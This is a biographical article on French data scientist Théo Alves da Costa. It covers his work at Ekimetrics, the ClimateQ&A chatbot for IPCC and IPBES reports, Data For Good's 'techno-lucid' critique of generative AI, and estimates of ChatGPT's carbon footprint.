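# Théo Alves da Costa: data scientist, head of AI for climate at Ekimetrics and co-president of Data For Good

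## Education, early data science work and career at Ekimetrics

Théo Alves da Costa is a French data scientist who applies artificial intelligence (AI) to environmental and social questions. At Ekimetrics, a French data science consultancy, Alves da Costa has led the unit for AI, sustainability and climate and helped to build ClimateQ&A, a tool that answers questions from scientific reports on climate and biodiversity. Alongside that job, Alves da Costa has served as co-president of Data For Good, an association of technology volunteers. Ekimetrics sells AI tools to companies, some of them meant to cut emissions, while Data For Good asks whether a given tool is needed and how much it harms the environment.

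A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict, and so produce, text. Training is the one-off computation that uses data to set a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Inference is the computation done each time someone uses the trained model, so its total grows with the number of users. CO2 equivalent expresses different greenhouse gases as the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect, so accountants can add methane and carbon dioxide together.

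### Education and early code

The available biographies of Alves da Costa, short texts written for events, do not mention a school, a degree or the year of joining Ekimetrics. The earliest firm date comes from the epidemic modelling library *pyepidemics*. In the description of its last version, Ekimetrics listed Alves da Costa first among the contributors and named the company as employer. That version came out on 10 December 2020, according to the release history in piwheels' *pyepidemics* (2020), so Alves da Costa was at Ekimetrics by the end of 2020, and possibly well before.

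Alves da Costa's early interests can be traced through code published under the account name TheoLvs on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. The most popular project on the profile, with 111 stars (roughly, bookmarks by other users), is a set of notebooks on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards and penalties. Alves da Costa calls the notebooks personal experiments.

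*Westworld*, by Alves da Costa (TheoLvs), is a library for simulating many agents that share a space. He named it after the television series, based its design on Unity, a program for making video games, and intended it for uses such as logistics, retail and epidemiology. The user sets up a space, with or without a grid, and adds agents, obstacles, objects to collect and triggers. The agents can wander, flee, find a path or see within a limited range. In the *Quickstart* example, rabbits compete to find and eat food. The purpose is to see what patterns emerge in the population when the user programs only the rules for each rabbit. Alves da Costa labelled the library "extremely experimental" and listed easy integration with reinforcement learning as still to be done.

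Alves da Costa writes in TheoLvs's *Welcome to beth documentation* that the chess project *beth* began when he rediscovered chess through the Netflix series *The Queen's Gambit* and wanted algorithms that would help with learning the game. The plans in *Open source chess AI engine*, the project's entry in PyPI, the public index of Python software, included a guide for human learners and an opponent that would match a player's level to help them improve. The software itself was more modest. Its main engine looks ahead through possible moves, assumes that the opponent will always choose the best reply, and skips lines of play that cannot change its choice. It follows written rules and does not learn. Alves da Costa put its strength at about 1000 on the Elo scale, which is around a beginner's level. The project also included a first attempt at a neural network that predicts the next move from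 earlier ones.

Unlike the hobby projects, *pyepidemics* had a public purpose. According to Ekimetrics' *pyepidemics*, the company developed the library within CoData, a coalition of French AI companies, to help the French government respond to COVID-19. The first version appeared on 31 May 2020. Unlike *westworld*, which models individuals, *pyepidemics* models groups. Its simplest model, SIR, divides the population into susceptible (S), infected (I) and recovered (R) people. Each day, β × S × I / N people move from susceptible to infected, where N is the whole population and β is the number of people one infected person would infect per day if everyone were susceptible. Each day, γ × I people also recover, so an infection lasts 1/γ days on average.

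The library's example uses a population of 67 million, about that of France, with β at 3.3/4 and γ at 1/4. An infected person is therefore infectious for four days and, at the outset, infects 3.3 others. Infections grow as long as the susceptible share of the population stays above γ/β, or about 30 percent, so they start to fall only after about 70 percent of people have caught the disease. If a lockdown halves β, they start to fall after about 39 percent have caught it, and the peak is lower and later. The library was designed for such comparisons, and its users could test lockdowns, contact tracing and testing in more elaborate models with intensive care beds, different levels of symptoms, age groups and regions.

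The main weakness of any such model is its parameters, because small errors in β compound daily. *pyepidemics* calibrates them by running the model with trial values, comparing the curve with recorded data, and using the result to choose better values for the next run. It came with tools that fetched data on cases, hospital beds and contacts between age groups, but only for France. It is unclear how much the government relied on this work, because Ekimetrics named no ministry or agency in the library's description as having used the results.

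None of these projects has a large following, and only *pyepidemics* has firm dates. They show a consistent interest in building simplified models of systems to test decisions before anyone makes them. Two other projects on the profile belong to Data For Good and address social questions. One studies public responses to climate change, and the other automates the Bechdel test, a simple check on how films portray women.

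### Ekimetrics and its climate unit

Ekimetrics was founded in 2006 and began by measuring the effect of marketing. It uses data on a company's past spending and sales to estimate statistically which advertising, such as television, online or in shops, brought in sales. Mines Paris – PSL's *Making AI a lever for sustainable performance* (2026), published when co-founder Jean-Baptiste Bouzige received an entrepreneurship prize from the engineering school, reports that the firm had 200 clients in 50 countries, had deployed more than 2,000 AI solutions and aimed to reach 1,500 employees by 2028. In an earlier account of itself, Ekimetrics counted over 400 data scientists, engineers and other specialists in Paris, London, New York, Hong Kong and Shanghai. It also credited its work with more than €1 billion in profit for customers since 2006, and with helping them avoid 7,000 tons of CO2 in 2022.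 That account does not explain how either figure was calculated, so readers cannot tell what would have happened without the consultants, which a claim of avoided emissions depends on.

Ekimetrics moved into sustainability late in its history. According to the timeline in its *Our positive impact*, the company set up a sustainability team in Paris in 2020, launched a commercial offer in 2022 and became a purpose-driven company in 2023. That status gave it social and environmental objectives, which an independent body assesses. Its stated mission is to use data science and AI to speed up other organisations' move towards sustainability.

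The timeline is not reliable to the year. It gives 2026 as the year Ekimetrics joined the Coalition for Sustainable AI, which France launched with two United Nations agencies, but the coalition's February 2025 press kit already lists the company as a member (*Vers une intelligence artificielle durable* (2025)). The 2020 date for the sustainability team comes from the same timeline, where Ekimetrics does not say who founded or first led the team.

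Ekimetrics also measures its own emissions. It says an in-house dashboard tracks the carbon footprint of cloud computing in every client project. Most of the firm's emissions come from other sources, with purchases of goods and services accounting for 51 percent and business flights for 19 percent.

Alves da Costa explained the thinking behind the climate offer in July 2022, in two articles with Laurent Félix, then the company's general manager for France. In *Sustainability*, Alves da Costa and Félix (2022) first criticise the use of a single number, gross domestic product, to steer economies. They borrow an alternative from the economist Kate Raworth, whose "doughnut" is the space between a social foundation, below which people lack what they need, and an ecological ceiling, above which the economy damages the planet. A company that wants to operate inside that space has to watch several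 indicators at once, and these can contradict one another. They therefore propose that companies measure the indicators, decide between them where they conflict, and optimise the business accordingly. They appeal to companies' self-interest more than to virtue, citing regulation, shortages of raw materials, activist investors and young recruits who expect more of an employer, and they warn the most polluting industries that they face extinction if they do not change.

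Félix and Alves da Costa (2022), in *How to leverage AI and data science to make business sustainable*, argue that companies should start with a rough statistical estimate of their carbon impact, which takes only weeks, and act on it rather than wait for consultants to count every gram. In their example, this estimate identifies 60 percent of a company's impact. While the company works on that part, AI models a further 20 percent, for instance by extracting figures from text to fill gaps in the data, and conventional accounting covers the last 20 percent.

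This is sensible if the large sources are easy to spot, as they often are. But to know that 60 percent is in hand one needs an estimate of the whole, and at that stage the whole is itself a rough estimate. An emission source that the model misses altogether would not show up as a gap. Félix and Alves da Costa report no client's emissions before and after, so the articles explain the method without testing it. They are also, in part, sales material. The second one presents three products:

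- Transition Score tracks environmental, social and governance (ESG) indicators across a company's brands and markets and simulates the effect of future commitments.
- Pathways estimates a carbon footprint and recommends a course of reductions towards net zero.
- ESG Platform analyses text from company and activist websites, news media, financial analysts and social networks, to help managers decide where to put money and time.

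Félix and Alves da Costa also urge caution in the same article, quoting the IPCC, the international body that assesses climate science, as saying that digital technology can help reduce emissions but can also do harm without proper governance. They ask companies to question whether they need a technology, to treat it only as a means, and to measure its indirect as well as direct effects. They do not quantify the footprint of their own tools. Still, the article, which was written to sell AI, shows that Alves da Costa was already questioning the need for technology before ChatGPT existed.

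For a 2023 business event, the French public investment bank Bpifrance (2023) introduced Alves da Costa as head of the "AI for Sustainability and Climate" unit and said he used AI to automate ESG reporting and help small and medium-sized firms cut their emissions. ESG reports draw on figures and statements scattered across many documents, so they are an obvious candidate for software that reads text. Bpifrance did not say how many firms the unit had helped or by how much their emissions fell.

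### The post at Ekimetrics since 2022

Alves da Costa has held the title "Head of AI for Sustainability & Climate" since at least 7 July 2022, the date of the first article with Félix. An undated speaker's biography from the French chamber of commerce in Hong Kong (FCCIHK) also gives this title, along with the role at Data For Good, and calls Alves da Costa a "citizen hacker". The public record does not show what post Alves da Costa held before, or whether Alves da Costa was the unit's first head.

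It also does not settle whether Alves da Costa still has the job in late 2026. The last dated description of the post is Bpifrance's, from 2023. *ClimateQ&A* (De La Calzada, Alves Da Costa and colleagues, 2024), a research paper from March 2024, gives Ekimetrics email addresses for all four authors but no job titles. For an event that seems to date from later in the period, probably 2024, IMS Luxembourg presented Alves da Costa as an AI engineer and co-president of Data For Good and did not mention Ekimetrics. This is only weak evidence that he had left, since the organisers had invited him under the association's name and had little reason to mention an employer.

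## ClimateQ&A, a tool for questioning climate and biodiversity reports

Ekimetrics released ClimateQ&A in the spring of 2023, and it is free to use online. It draws its answers from the IPCC's climate reports and from those of the IPBES, the IPCC's counterpart for biodiversity.

The reports are the standard reference on both subjects, yet few people can use them. Ekimetrics counts more than 15,000 pages in the main ones, which come as PDF files in the six official languages of the United Nations. About half of the world's people speak none of those languages. The reports also qualify their findings with terms such as "high confidence", which have technical definitions. The IPCC cannot easily simplify its findings, because scientists and government representatives must agree on every sentence of its Summary for Policymakers, and strict rules then limit any rewording. Before a 2016 meeting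 on communication, Hoesung Lee, then the IPCC's chair, asked what use the reports were if many of their intended users could not understand or find them.

### The team and the launch

A team created ClimateQ&A, though some biographies name Alves da Costa alone as its creator. Ekimetrics' *Contact & feature requests* lists six developers from the company's research and development lab: Jean Lelong, Nina Achache, Gabriel Olympie, Nicolas Chesneau, Natalia De la Calzada and Alves da Costa. It also directs press requests to Alves da Costa, which may be why outsiders associate the tool with him alone.

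Alves da Costa wrote code for ClimateQ&A. Ekimetrics' *Commit History*, a public log of changes to the program, has dozens of entries under the account name TheoLvs between October 2023 and January 2024, ranging from the look of the page to the search. The log shows who uploaded a change, not who designed it. Ekimetrics also recorded an upload by Lelong in April 2023.

De La Calzada and colleagues date the launch of ClimateQ&A to March 2023 in one place and May 2023 in another. May cannot be right, because TheoLvs (2023), in *RELEASE*, posted version 0.2 on 3 April, and De La Calzada and colleagues analyse questions from that month in the same paper. Ekimetrics dates the launch to early April, and on 13 April Free Malaysia Today's *ChatGPT derivative answers questions about the climate* (2023) still described a trial version. Most likely a first version went online in March and the company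 publicised it in early April.

### How the 2023 version worked

ClimateQ&A uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program finds relevant passages in chosen documents and a language model writes an answer from them. A language model on its own answers from what it learned in training, which may be wrong or out of date.

The developers prepared the documents in advance, using optical character recognition to convert over 14,000 pages of reports from images into text. Their software split the text into passages, linking each paragraph to its section title and each figure to the passages that cite it. A small language model, SentenceBERT, then converted every passage into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar vectors.

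A common way to compare two vectors is to multiply their matching numbers and add up the results. Suppose vectors had only three numbers and a question about rich people's emissions became (0.8, 0.6, 0). A passage on household emissions at (0.6, 0.8, 0) would score 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, while one on glaciers at (0, 0.6, 0.8) would score 0.36. The program would pick the passage on household emissions. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers but are compared in the same way.

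One question Ekimetrics reports is "Should we eat the rich?" Before searching, the program had the language model rewrite this as a question about how best to cut the carbon footprint of the very rich. It then turned the new question into a vector and used Faiss, a fast search program from Facebook, to compare it with every stored passage. Paragraphs on how emissions vary with income, for example, should rank near the top. A classifier then removed any passage that was not about climate.

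The program combined the question and the remaining passages in a single prompt, with an instruction to answer only from those passages, and sent it to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo model. The model wrote an answer with numbered notes. Users could check the answer against the ten most relevant passages, which appeared beside it with page numbers. They could write in any language, choose which reports to search, and ask for an answer written for the general public, experts or children.

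In the same example, someone who asks about eating the rich is probably asking about inequality or power, but gets an answer about carbon footprints. Ekimetrics acknowledges that the rewriting softens questions. Every later step uses the new wording, so the search cannot recover what the rewriting removed.

The tool also did badly when users asked for the conclusions of a whole report, because it answered from ten passages and no ten passages contain them. It could not say which French party had the strongest climate measures, because the reports do not cover that. The first version gave no preference to summaries or recent reports and could not read numbers from charts and tables. None of the developers was a climate or biodiversity scientist, though scientists gave feedback.

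Ekimetrics estimated the emissions of one question at about 0.482 grams of CO2 equivalent, excluding the training of OpenAI's model. At that rate, 30,000 questions would produce about 14 kilograms, as much as driving a car 66 kilometres. Calling a tool "frugal AI" requires asking whether anyone needs it, as well as keeping its footprint small.

### What people asked

Users asked more than 13,000 questions in the first few weeks, according to Ekimetrics, and over 30,000 by February 2024. De La Calzada and colleagues, with Alves da Costa as second author, treated the questions as a new kind of opinion survey. Pollsters usually offer a fixed set of answers about climate change, so they learn little about what people would ask.

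The researchers began with 7,000 questions from April 2023. They removed exact repeats, most of which were examples suggested on the site, and anything their software could not classify. That left 3,425, just under half. They turned these into vectors, grouped similar ones into 130 clusters, and read the clusters by hand to assign topics and mark each cluster as general or personal.

Climate change and greenhouse gas emissions accounted for 43.1 percent of the questions. The Earth system, which includes sea level, ice and forests, followed with 12.1 percent, and energy with 10.5 percent. Only 2.9 percent, or 101 questions, concerned biodiversity. The researchers suggest that the tool's name and interface steered people towards climate, and that the media cover biodiversity less. The tool's sources probably contributed too. Ekimetrics' announcement lists the IPBES reports among the features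 added after the launch, so the tool may have had little material on biodiversity for at least part of that April.

Up to 25.8 percent of the questions were personal, for instance about the effects of a diet or the future of the place where someone lives. This figure is an upper bound because the researchers marked whole clusters, not single questions. About a third of these questions, 8.8 percent of the total, asked what climate change would do to a particular area, which the researchers describe as only "possibly tied" to the user's own circumstances. A student's homework question about the Alps, for example, would also count as personal. It is still plausible that many people want local answers, which global reports are not written to give.

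The researchers note that the sample was mainly French, and many users asked about large water reservoirs because these were a controversy in France that spring. The users had also sought out a new climate chatbot in its first weeks, so they are unlikely to be typical even of people in France. De La Calzada and colleagues presented the work as a poster at a 2024 workshop on machine learning and climate change. They studied the questions and did not check whether the answers were correct.

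*LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (Liu, Xie and Jiang, 2026) compares 3,033 questions put to ClimateQ&A with other conversations between people and language models, and with a climate science benchmark (a standard set of test questions). A language model labelled each question by topic and purpose. About 24 percent of the ClimateQ&A questions asked for a fact, and about 33 percent asked for reasoning or an explanation of causes. In the benchmark, looking up facts made up as much as 60 percent of the weight, and almost none of the questions concerned policy or the energy transition. A model could therefore do well on the benchmark and still answer users' questions poorly.

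Liu and colleagues also found that the topics of ClimateQ&A questions matched those of the IPCC's latest assessment with a similarity of 86 percent. The figure compares how much attention each topic gets, not how many of the questions the reports answer. A question about the vineyards of one valley and a global chapter on agriculture fall under the same topic, even if the chapter never mentions the valley. The finding is therefore compatible with the 2024 paper's warning that the reports may not answer everyone's questions.

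### How good the answers are

Ekimetrics tested the search by sampling a thousand paragraphs, having a language model write a question that each could answer, and checking whether the search found the original paragraph. The paragraph was among the top ten results in three cases out of four. This figure is useful for comparing search methods, but it is hard to interpret as a measure of how well the search works. A question written from a paragraph tends to reuse its words, which makes the paragraph easier to find than it would be with a question from a member of the public. But a search that misses the original may still find another paragraph that answers the question just as well. For the written answers, Ekimetrics set up a comparison with the IPCC's own answers, which it describes as a qualitative measure.

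*Integrating artificial intelligence with expert knowledge in global environmental assessments* (Muccione, Vaghefi and colleagues, 2024) is the only outside comparison found for this report that includes ClimateQ&A. The researchers asked three climate chatbots how much of climate change is due to fossil fuels. Only ClimateQ&A's answer reflected the full magnitude of the emissions, while ChatClimate's covered just the past decade. Several of the researchers had built ChatClimate, so they had no reason to favour ClimateQ&A, but a single question is not enough to rank the three chatbots.

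Vaghefi, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested ChatClimate more fully in *chatClimate*. They put 13 questions to three versions of a chatbot: GPT-4 alone, GPT-4 confined to passages from the IPCC's latest assessment, and a hybrid that could use both those passages and its own knowledge. IPCC authors on the team scored the accuracy of the answers from 1 to 5. When asked whether warming could still be limited to 1.5°C, GPT-4 alone scored 3. The other two scored 5 because they gave the emission cuts required or the report's reasons why the target had become harder to reach. The hybrid was the most accurate overall.

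ClimateQ&A resembles the confined version, which had an advantage that the overall result does not reflect. When asked whether glaciers in Scotland will melt, the hybrid replied that this was very likely, although Scotland has no glaciers, while the confined version said it did not have enough information.

Relying on retrieved passages can also produce outdated answers. When the researchers asked when warming would reach 1.5°C, both versions with access to the reports said between 2030 and 2052, and scored 4 and 5. That answer came from a passage in a 2021 report that summarizes what the IPCC had concluded in 2018. A similarity search finds text on the right subject but cannot distinguish a current finding from a summary of an older one. ClimateQ&A's first version ignored the age of its documents, so it could make the same error.

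Models have improved much since GPT-3.5. *CLINB* (Huebscher, Mach and colleagues, 2025) tested models including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, without web search, on real questions from ChatClimate's users. The best models often wrote at the level of someone with a doctorate, and their answers beat those that specialists had put together with a weaker model's help. But 10 to 25 percent of their references were invented.

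This changes the case for a tool like ClimateQ&A, because by 2025 a good general model could answer plenty of climate science questions without being given the reports, but could not reliably show where a claim came from. ClimateQ&A displays passages from its own store, so the sources exist. The model can still misinterpret them or attach a citation to the wrong sentence, which is why Ekimetrics' *About ClimateQ&A* tells users to check the sources. A general model with web search can also link to real documents, but Huebscher and colleagues did not test this setup.

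### Later versions and upkeep

Some later changes addressed weaknesses in the first version. In December 2023, Alves da Costa added a check that stops the program from answering when it finds no relevant documents. Version 1.3 added figures from the reports to the search. According to Ekimetrics' *ClimateQ&A now features image interpretation*, a model that can read images writes a description of each figure, and the program searches those descriptions. The company called the feature experimental.

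In June 2025, timeki (2025) posted an update in *talk_to_ipcc* that went further towards the local answers users had wanted. It included version 1.7, with a section for questions about places in France, and let users query climate projections from the IPCC and from DRIAS, a French service for regional projections. For these projections, the program looks up numbers in a database and draws graphs and maps, which a search through paragraphs cannot do. Nguyen, Hallgren and colleagues (2025), who designed a system for agriculture, similarly argue in *My Climate CoPilot* that accurate answers need climate data as well as scientific literature.

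By then other people were doing much of the coding. The recent entries in Ekimetrics' *Commit History* come from the accounts timeki and armanddemasson. They include a switch to a small model listed as "gpt5-o-mini", apparently from OpenAI's GPT-5 family, which runs on Microsoft's Azure cloud service. The search also moved to Azure, in about September 2025.

It is unclear whether ClimateQ&A still worked at the end of 2026. Its developers maintained it until at least the autumn of 2025, but in about May 2026 its page on Hugging Face, the site that hosts the program, showed a "Runtime error", according to Ekimetrics' file listing there. The newest changes in the log, including the new model and support for a recent version of the Python programming language, are undated, so they may have been made before the failure or as part of a repair.

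## Data For Good and the turn to questioning generative AI

Data For Good is a French non-profit association whose volunteers build software for charities and campaign groups. The volunteers are data scientists, developers, designers and product managers, whom small charities can rarely afford to hire. The association runs roughly one season a year, during which volunteers support about ten social or environmental projects.

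*Les grands défis de l’IA générative* (2023), Data For Good's white paper on generative AI, dates the association to 2014, although the copyright notice on its website starts in 2015. By July 2023 the association counted over 4,000 volunteers and more than 100 projects. Lou Welgryn, who has led it with Alves da Costa, told Planet is the Limit, a French podcast on the environment, that it had over 7,000 volunteers and more than 130 projects. The episode was recorded after the Paris AI summit of February 2025. Ten projects a season are too few to occupy 7,000 people, so many of these volunteers are not working on a project at any given time.

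*Faire un don*, Data For Good's donation page for 2026, does not update the count, but Data For Good (2026) scheduled the online launch of its fifteenth season for 7 November 2026. The association described itself as 100 percent volunteer in 2023, but it now has a salaried team, which it invites donors to meet at a party.

### Alves da Costa's role

Welgryn was almost certainly not a founder of Data For Good, although Green IO, a podcast on sustainable digital technology, introduced her and Alves da Costa as its two founders. She told Planet is the Limit that her first commitment of this kind was to a party of young candidates that ran in the 2017 parliamentary elections. She also said she had been co-president of Data For Good for seven years before going full-time "in January", apparently January 2025. She therefore became co-president in about 2018, some four years after the association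 began.

The association's own account does not name Alves da Costa as a founder either. He, Welgryn and Benjamin Rouif sign the white paper's foreword as "responsables", the people in charge. It is unclear when he joined or became co-president, and this can't be inferred from Welgryn's dates, because one co-president can change while the other stays.

He was among the leaders by July 2023, when the white paper came out. FCCIHK's *Theo Alves Da Costa*, an undated biography, calls him co-president and gives the same figure of over 4,000 volunteers, so it probably dates from about that time. His GitHub profile, TheoLvs, gives his title as "Co-Lead" and mentions a data science degree from École Centrale Paris.

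The latest clear evidence that Alves da Costa and Welgryn shared the presidency comes from two speaker biographies, IMS Luxembourg's *Théo Alves Da Costa* and *Lou Welgryn*, which both give the title of co-president. Welgryn's also lists a job at Carbon4Finance, so it seems to predate her move to full-time work for the association. Later, the podcast's host called her president, while Favikon's *Who is Lou Welgryn?*, a marketing company's blog post and a weak source, calls her secretary general. Alves da Costa is still close to the association in 2026, whatever his title. Donors who give €60 a month receive a signed copy of a book he wrote with Welgryn, *IA, le grand enfumage* (roughly, "AI, the great smokescreen").

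### Projects

Alves da Costa's GitHub profile includes two Data For Good projects, and a public index lists him as a contributor to a third. The descriptions are short and do not show how much of the work he did.

The *bechdelai* project uses AI to apply the Bechdel test, which a film passes if at least two women in it talk to each other about something other than a man. A program has to identify which characters are women, which lines they say to each other, and the topic of those lines. The topic is probably the hardest to identify. Two women discussing a murder case may be talking about their work or about the man they suspect, and human viewers would also disagree about which it is.

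The result for a single film means little, since a serious film about a woman alone at sea fails and a sexist one can pass because of a brief exchange about shoes. The test is more informative over hundreds of films, where it can show whether women's conversations are generally missing. Checking that many films by hand would be tedious, which is a good reason to automate the test. Alves da Costa's one-line description does not include any findings, so it is hard to judge whether the program revealed such a pattern.

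The tool for studying public responses to climate change, *climatewatch*, had only three stars on the TheoLvs profile. It consists mainly of notebooks, which mix code with its results. Alves da Costa returned to the subject in the 2024 paper on the questions people asked ClimateQ&A.

*Contributors*, from the index ecosyste.ms, lists Alves da Costa as a contributor to QuotaClimat, a tool that measures how much the media cover the climate crisis. Data For Good's partners were a consortium around the groups QuotaClimat and Climat Médias. A campaign for more coverage needs to measure it, and the result depends on what counts as coverage. A program that searched for the word "climate" would include a report on the business climate and miss one on a failed harvest. It would also count an hour of climate denial the same as an hour of climate science. Such a count is much more useful for comparing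 channels or months under the same rules than as an absolute figure.

More is known about how charities use some of the association's other projects, though Alves da Costa has no documented part in them. Welgryn told Planet is the Limit that volunteers had worked for two years with Bloom, an ocean campaign group. They built a database that tracks the 1,700 largest fishing vessels in real time and helps Bloom see when one enters a marine protected area. They also built a tool that helps volunteers at Canopée, a forest charity, find abusive clear-cutting sooner. In both cases the software finds what people would struggle to find by hand, and the charity decides how to respond.

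### How the white paper began

In 2018, before ChatGPT existed, Data For Good tried to set rules for its own profession by writing a Hippocratic oath for data scientists, which it says thousands of AI professionals signed. Such an oath can influence the people who build a system, but it has much less effect when they only use one that a foreign company has built, as most data scientists did when ChatGPT arrived. In the foreword to the white paper, Welgryn, Alves da Costa and Rouif cite the oath, say that they are watching the potential harms of generative AI "powerless", and conclude that they have to go further.

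The work began when a volunteer raised a copyright objection to the association's plan for publicizing an event. The association wanted to make the publicity images with Midjourney, a program that generates images from written descriptions, so that its graphic designer could produce more. Midjourney, like other image generators, was trained on artists' pictures, and many artists had no practical way to refuse.

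At the same time, the association's leaders realised how much generative AI had sped up their projects in the previous months, including those on illegal fishing, biodiversity loss and sexism in film. They could not dismiss that benefit, because their projects depended on people's spare time. The foreword's three signatories write that they became obsessed with the technology's effect on society. Several dozen volunteers worked on the white paper from January to June 2023.

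While the volunteers were writing, Ekimetrics launched ClimateQ&A, which uses generative AI. Alves da Costa was therefore questioning the technology and working with it in the same months, and he knew from his own work what it was good for.

The white paper has four chapters, on the reliability of information, on authorship and personal data, on bias, and on the environment. The copyright question became part of the second, where the volunteers ask whether an AI's output belongs to the owner of the training data, the maker of the model, the company that supplies the service or the person who typed the request. They also describe the Italian data protection authority's ban on ChatGPT and the changes OpenAI made to have it lifted.

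In the chapter on bias, Data For Good describes how OpenAI's image generator DALL-E added words such as "female" or "black" to users' requests to make the people in its images more varied. The volunteers point out that this helps the two groups that get the most publicity. It also leaves the training data unchanged, so a group for which nobody adds a word stays as rare or stereotyped as before.

The chapter on the environment is the longest, at 28 of the 108 pages, although the volunteer's objection had nothing to do with the environment. It includes estimates of the emissions from training and using ChatGPT's model. Many people wrote these chapters, so the foreword is much better evidence of what Alves da Costa himself thought.

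### Techno-lucidity

In the title of their foreword, Welgryn, Alves da Costa and Rouif call on readers to become "techno-lucid". They define this as being clear about the place we want to give technology, which means asking why before how. They want society to drop unnecessary uses and decide collectively which of the remaining uses deserve limited resources.

They set this against two common views of AI. One, which they attribute to Silicon Valley, is that AI will bring a golden age and that innovation is an end in itself. The other is that machines will take over, as in the *Terminator* films. They write that most people hold neither view and let the technology into their lives without asking what it implies. In both views, AI determines the future, whether good or bad, and people have little say in it.

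Their argument rests on the claim that technology is never neutral, that people build it with an intention and within a way of thinking, and that it serves a dominant narrative. The part about intention is easy to accept, since a recommendation system built to keep people watching will favour whatever does so. But if a tool could only serve its original makers' purposes, Data For Good would have no reason to exist, since its mission, in the words of IMS Luxembourg, is to redirect digital technologies towards the public good. The claim makes better sense as a warning that a tool will keep serving its makers' purposes unless somebody redirects it.

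This is also why techno-lucidity differs from rejecting technology. The question in the foreword is under what conditions generative AI can be useful, so its usefulness has not been ruled out. Techno-lucidity also differs from faith in technology, because it allows people to reject a given use even when the tool works perfectly. Welgryn gave Planet is the Limit an example of AI that works very well and would do more harm if it worked better. She said a single Microsoft contract lets ExxonMobil extract 50,000 more barrels of oil a day with the help of AI, a figure she traced to Microsoft's own press release.

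Data For Good's tone has sharpened since 2023. On its donation page, the association calls for technology that is "less present" and says it wants to build a citizens' counterweight to the technology giants. It lobbies for laws, supports local groups that oppose harmful infrastructure, and is moving its own systems away from the large American companies. Its newsletter still carries the term *Techno-lucide* as its name, and on the sign-up page the association describes AI as being forced into daily life. It also continues to write software and plans more projects on democracy before the next presidential election, which suggests that it has not given up on technology.

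### Who decides which uses are superfluous

The association's own two cases are a fair test of the idea. Tracking fishing vessels seems to pass easily. The charity clearly needs the tool, since it cannot watch 1,700 ships by hand, and if generative AI helps a few volunteers finish it sooner, the benefit is large for the resources used. The Midjourney images seem to fail, because the association already had a graphic designer and an event can do without a few more pictures.

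But in both cases the reason for using AI was that the volunteers were short of time. If that justifies using it to write code about fishing, it also counts in favour of using it for a poster, which might attract the volunteers who write the code. Treating the two differently requires a judgement about how much each result matters and who is harmed, and people who agree on the facts can still disagree about that. A freelance illustrator would probably weigh the poster differently from a marine biologist. The foreword's signatories do not say what they decided about the images, which is a pity, because the decision would have shown how they apply their own principle.

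They also do not name a body or procedure for deciding for society as a whole, and write only that people should set priorities "collectively". In the Midjourney case, one volunteer spoke up and the leaders listened. That can work in an association whose members share its aims, but a country's citizens do not start with that agreement.

Welgryn has since told Planet is the Limit that citizens should first decide together which needs really require AI, and then plan enough infrastructure to meet them. She thinks France is doing the reverse, building data centres everywhere and leaving the rest to the market. She objected to a bill, then before parliament, that would let data centres count as projects of major national interest. That status would exempt them from many environmental rules and keep residents out of decisions about their own area. Data For Good now argues more generally that technology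 should be a "collective and democratic choice", and that a handful of companies currently make that choice alone.

This is a reasonable answer to who should decide about data centres, because a parliament can vote on planning rules and residents can attend a hearing about a building. It is much harder to apply to uses. The same servers can help a doctor summarise research and a teenager write a birthday rhyme, and no assembly can vote on each request. It can limit the number of servers, but if capacity then ran short, companies would most likely raise prices, and only the uses people could pay for would continue. An oil company would keep its contract long after a small charity had given up its subscription. To protect the charity, the assembly would have to rank uses after all, or set aside capacity for some of them.

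A vote might also go against the association. According to the white paper, ChatGPT gained about 100 million users within a few months, and many of them would presumably defend uses that Data For Good considers superfluous. If it lost, the association would have to accept the result or argue that the voters had not been lucid enough, and that argument would be hard to reconcile with a democratic choice.

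## AI's environmental footprint and the case for frugal AI

Alves da Costa has promoted AI as a way to cut pollution and has also signed warnings about its careless use. At a Bpifrance conference on AI and green industry, he said algorithms can be used to collect, predict, simulate, optimise, estimate or analyse. *Y a-t-il une IA pour sauver la planète ?* (2025), the booklet for a mock trial of AI that the magazine Usbek & Rica held at the Sorbonne that February, includes two of his examples. DeepHawk, a start-up from Rennes, uses images to check the quality of products. The clothing company Patagonia uses a range of algorithms to forecast demand, and so avoids making "hundreds of thousands of pieces" needlessly.

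Neither example needs a chatbot, and in both the environmental gain would come from wasting fewer physical goods. The booklet has no baseline for Patagonia, so it is impossible to tell how much an ordinary sales forecast would have saved. The magazine used Alves da Costa's words to argue the defence's case that AI can save the planet, and also called Welgryn as a witness.

Ekimetrics' *Drive Sustainability through Data from strategy to business impact* (2025) describes a workshop he co-hosted on using ESG data in company strategy, with speakers from Danone, Worldline and Orange Business. It lists him as partner and head of AI for sustainability, so he still held the post at least two years after Bpifrance described it.

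His more critical views appear in texts he co-wrote. The foreword to Data For Good's white paper lists the rebound effects of AI's many new uses among the harms that are hardest to measure. The title of his book with Welgryn, *IA, le grand enfumage*, is weak evidence that his view has hardened since.

### The 2023 estimates

Data For Good lists Alves da Costa among the white paper's authors but does not say which of the volunteers wrote the environmental chapter.

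For training, the volunteers took a published estimate for GPT-3, the model they treated as the one behind ChatGPT. Its training used 1,287 megawatt-hours of electricity and emitted 552 tonnes of CO2 equivalent. For use, they had no figures from OpenAI, so they combined other people's numbers into an estimate for January 2023:

- One request uses 3.96 watt-hours (Wh), a figure from a trial of BLOOM, an open model of almost the same size as GPT-3.
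- Thirteen million people make 15 requests each per day, or 195 million in all. That comes to about 23 million kilowatt-hours (kWh) a month.
- Cooling and other overheads add 10 percent, for a total of 25.3 million kWh.
- At the world average of 0.39 kg of CO2 equivalent per kWh, this electricity causes 9,867 tonnes of emissions.
- Making the 3,617 servers adds 246 tonnes, if their manufacture is spread over a life of six years.

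The total for a single month is 10,113 tonnes, about 18 times the training figure. The training figure doesn't include the servers, but the ratio is still about 18 when they are removed from the monthly total.

The 3.96 Wh per request is the weakest number, because BLOOM's server handled only 558 requests an hour during the trial and drew power even when idle. ChatGPT handled millions an hour, so each request's share of the idle power was much smaller. The volunteers also cite another author's range of 1 to 23 million kWh a month for ChatGPT, and their own estimate is at the very top of it. At the bottom of that range, a month's electricity use would cause about 430 tonnes of emissions, less than the training did.

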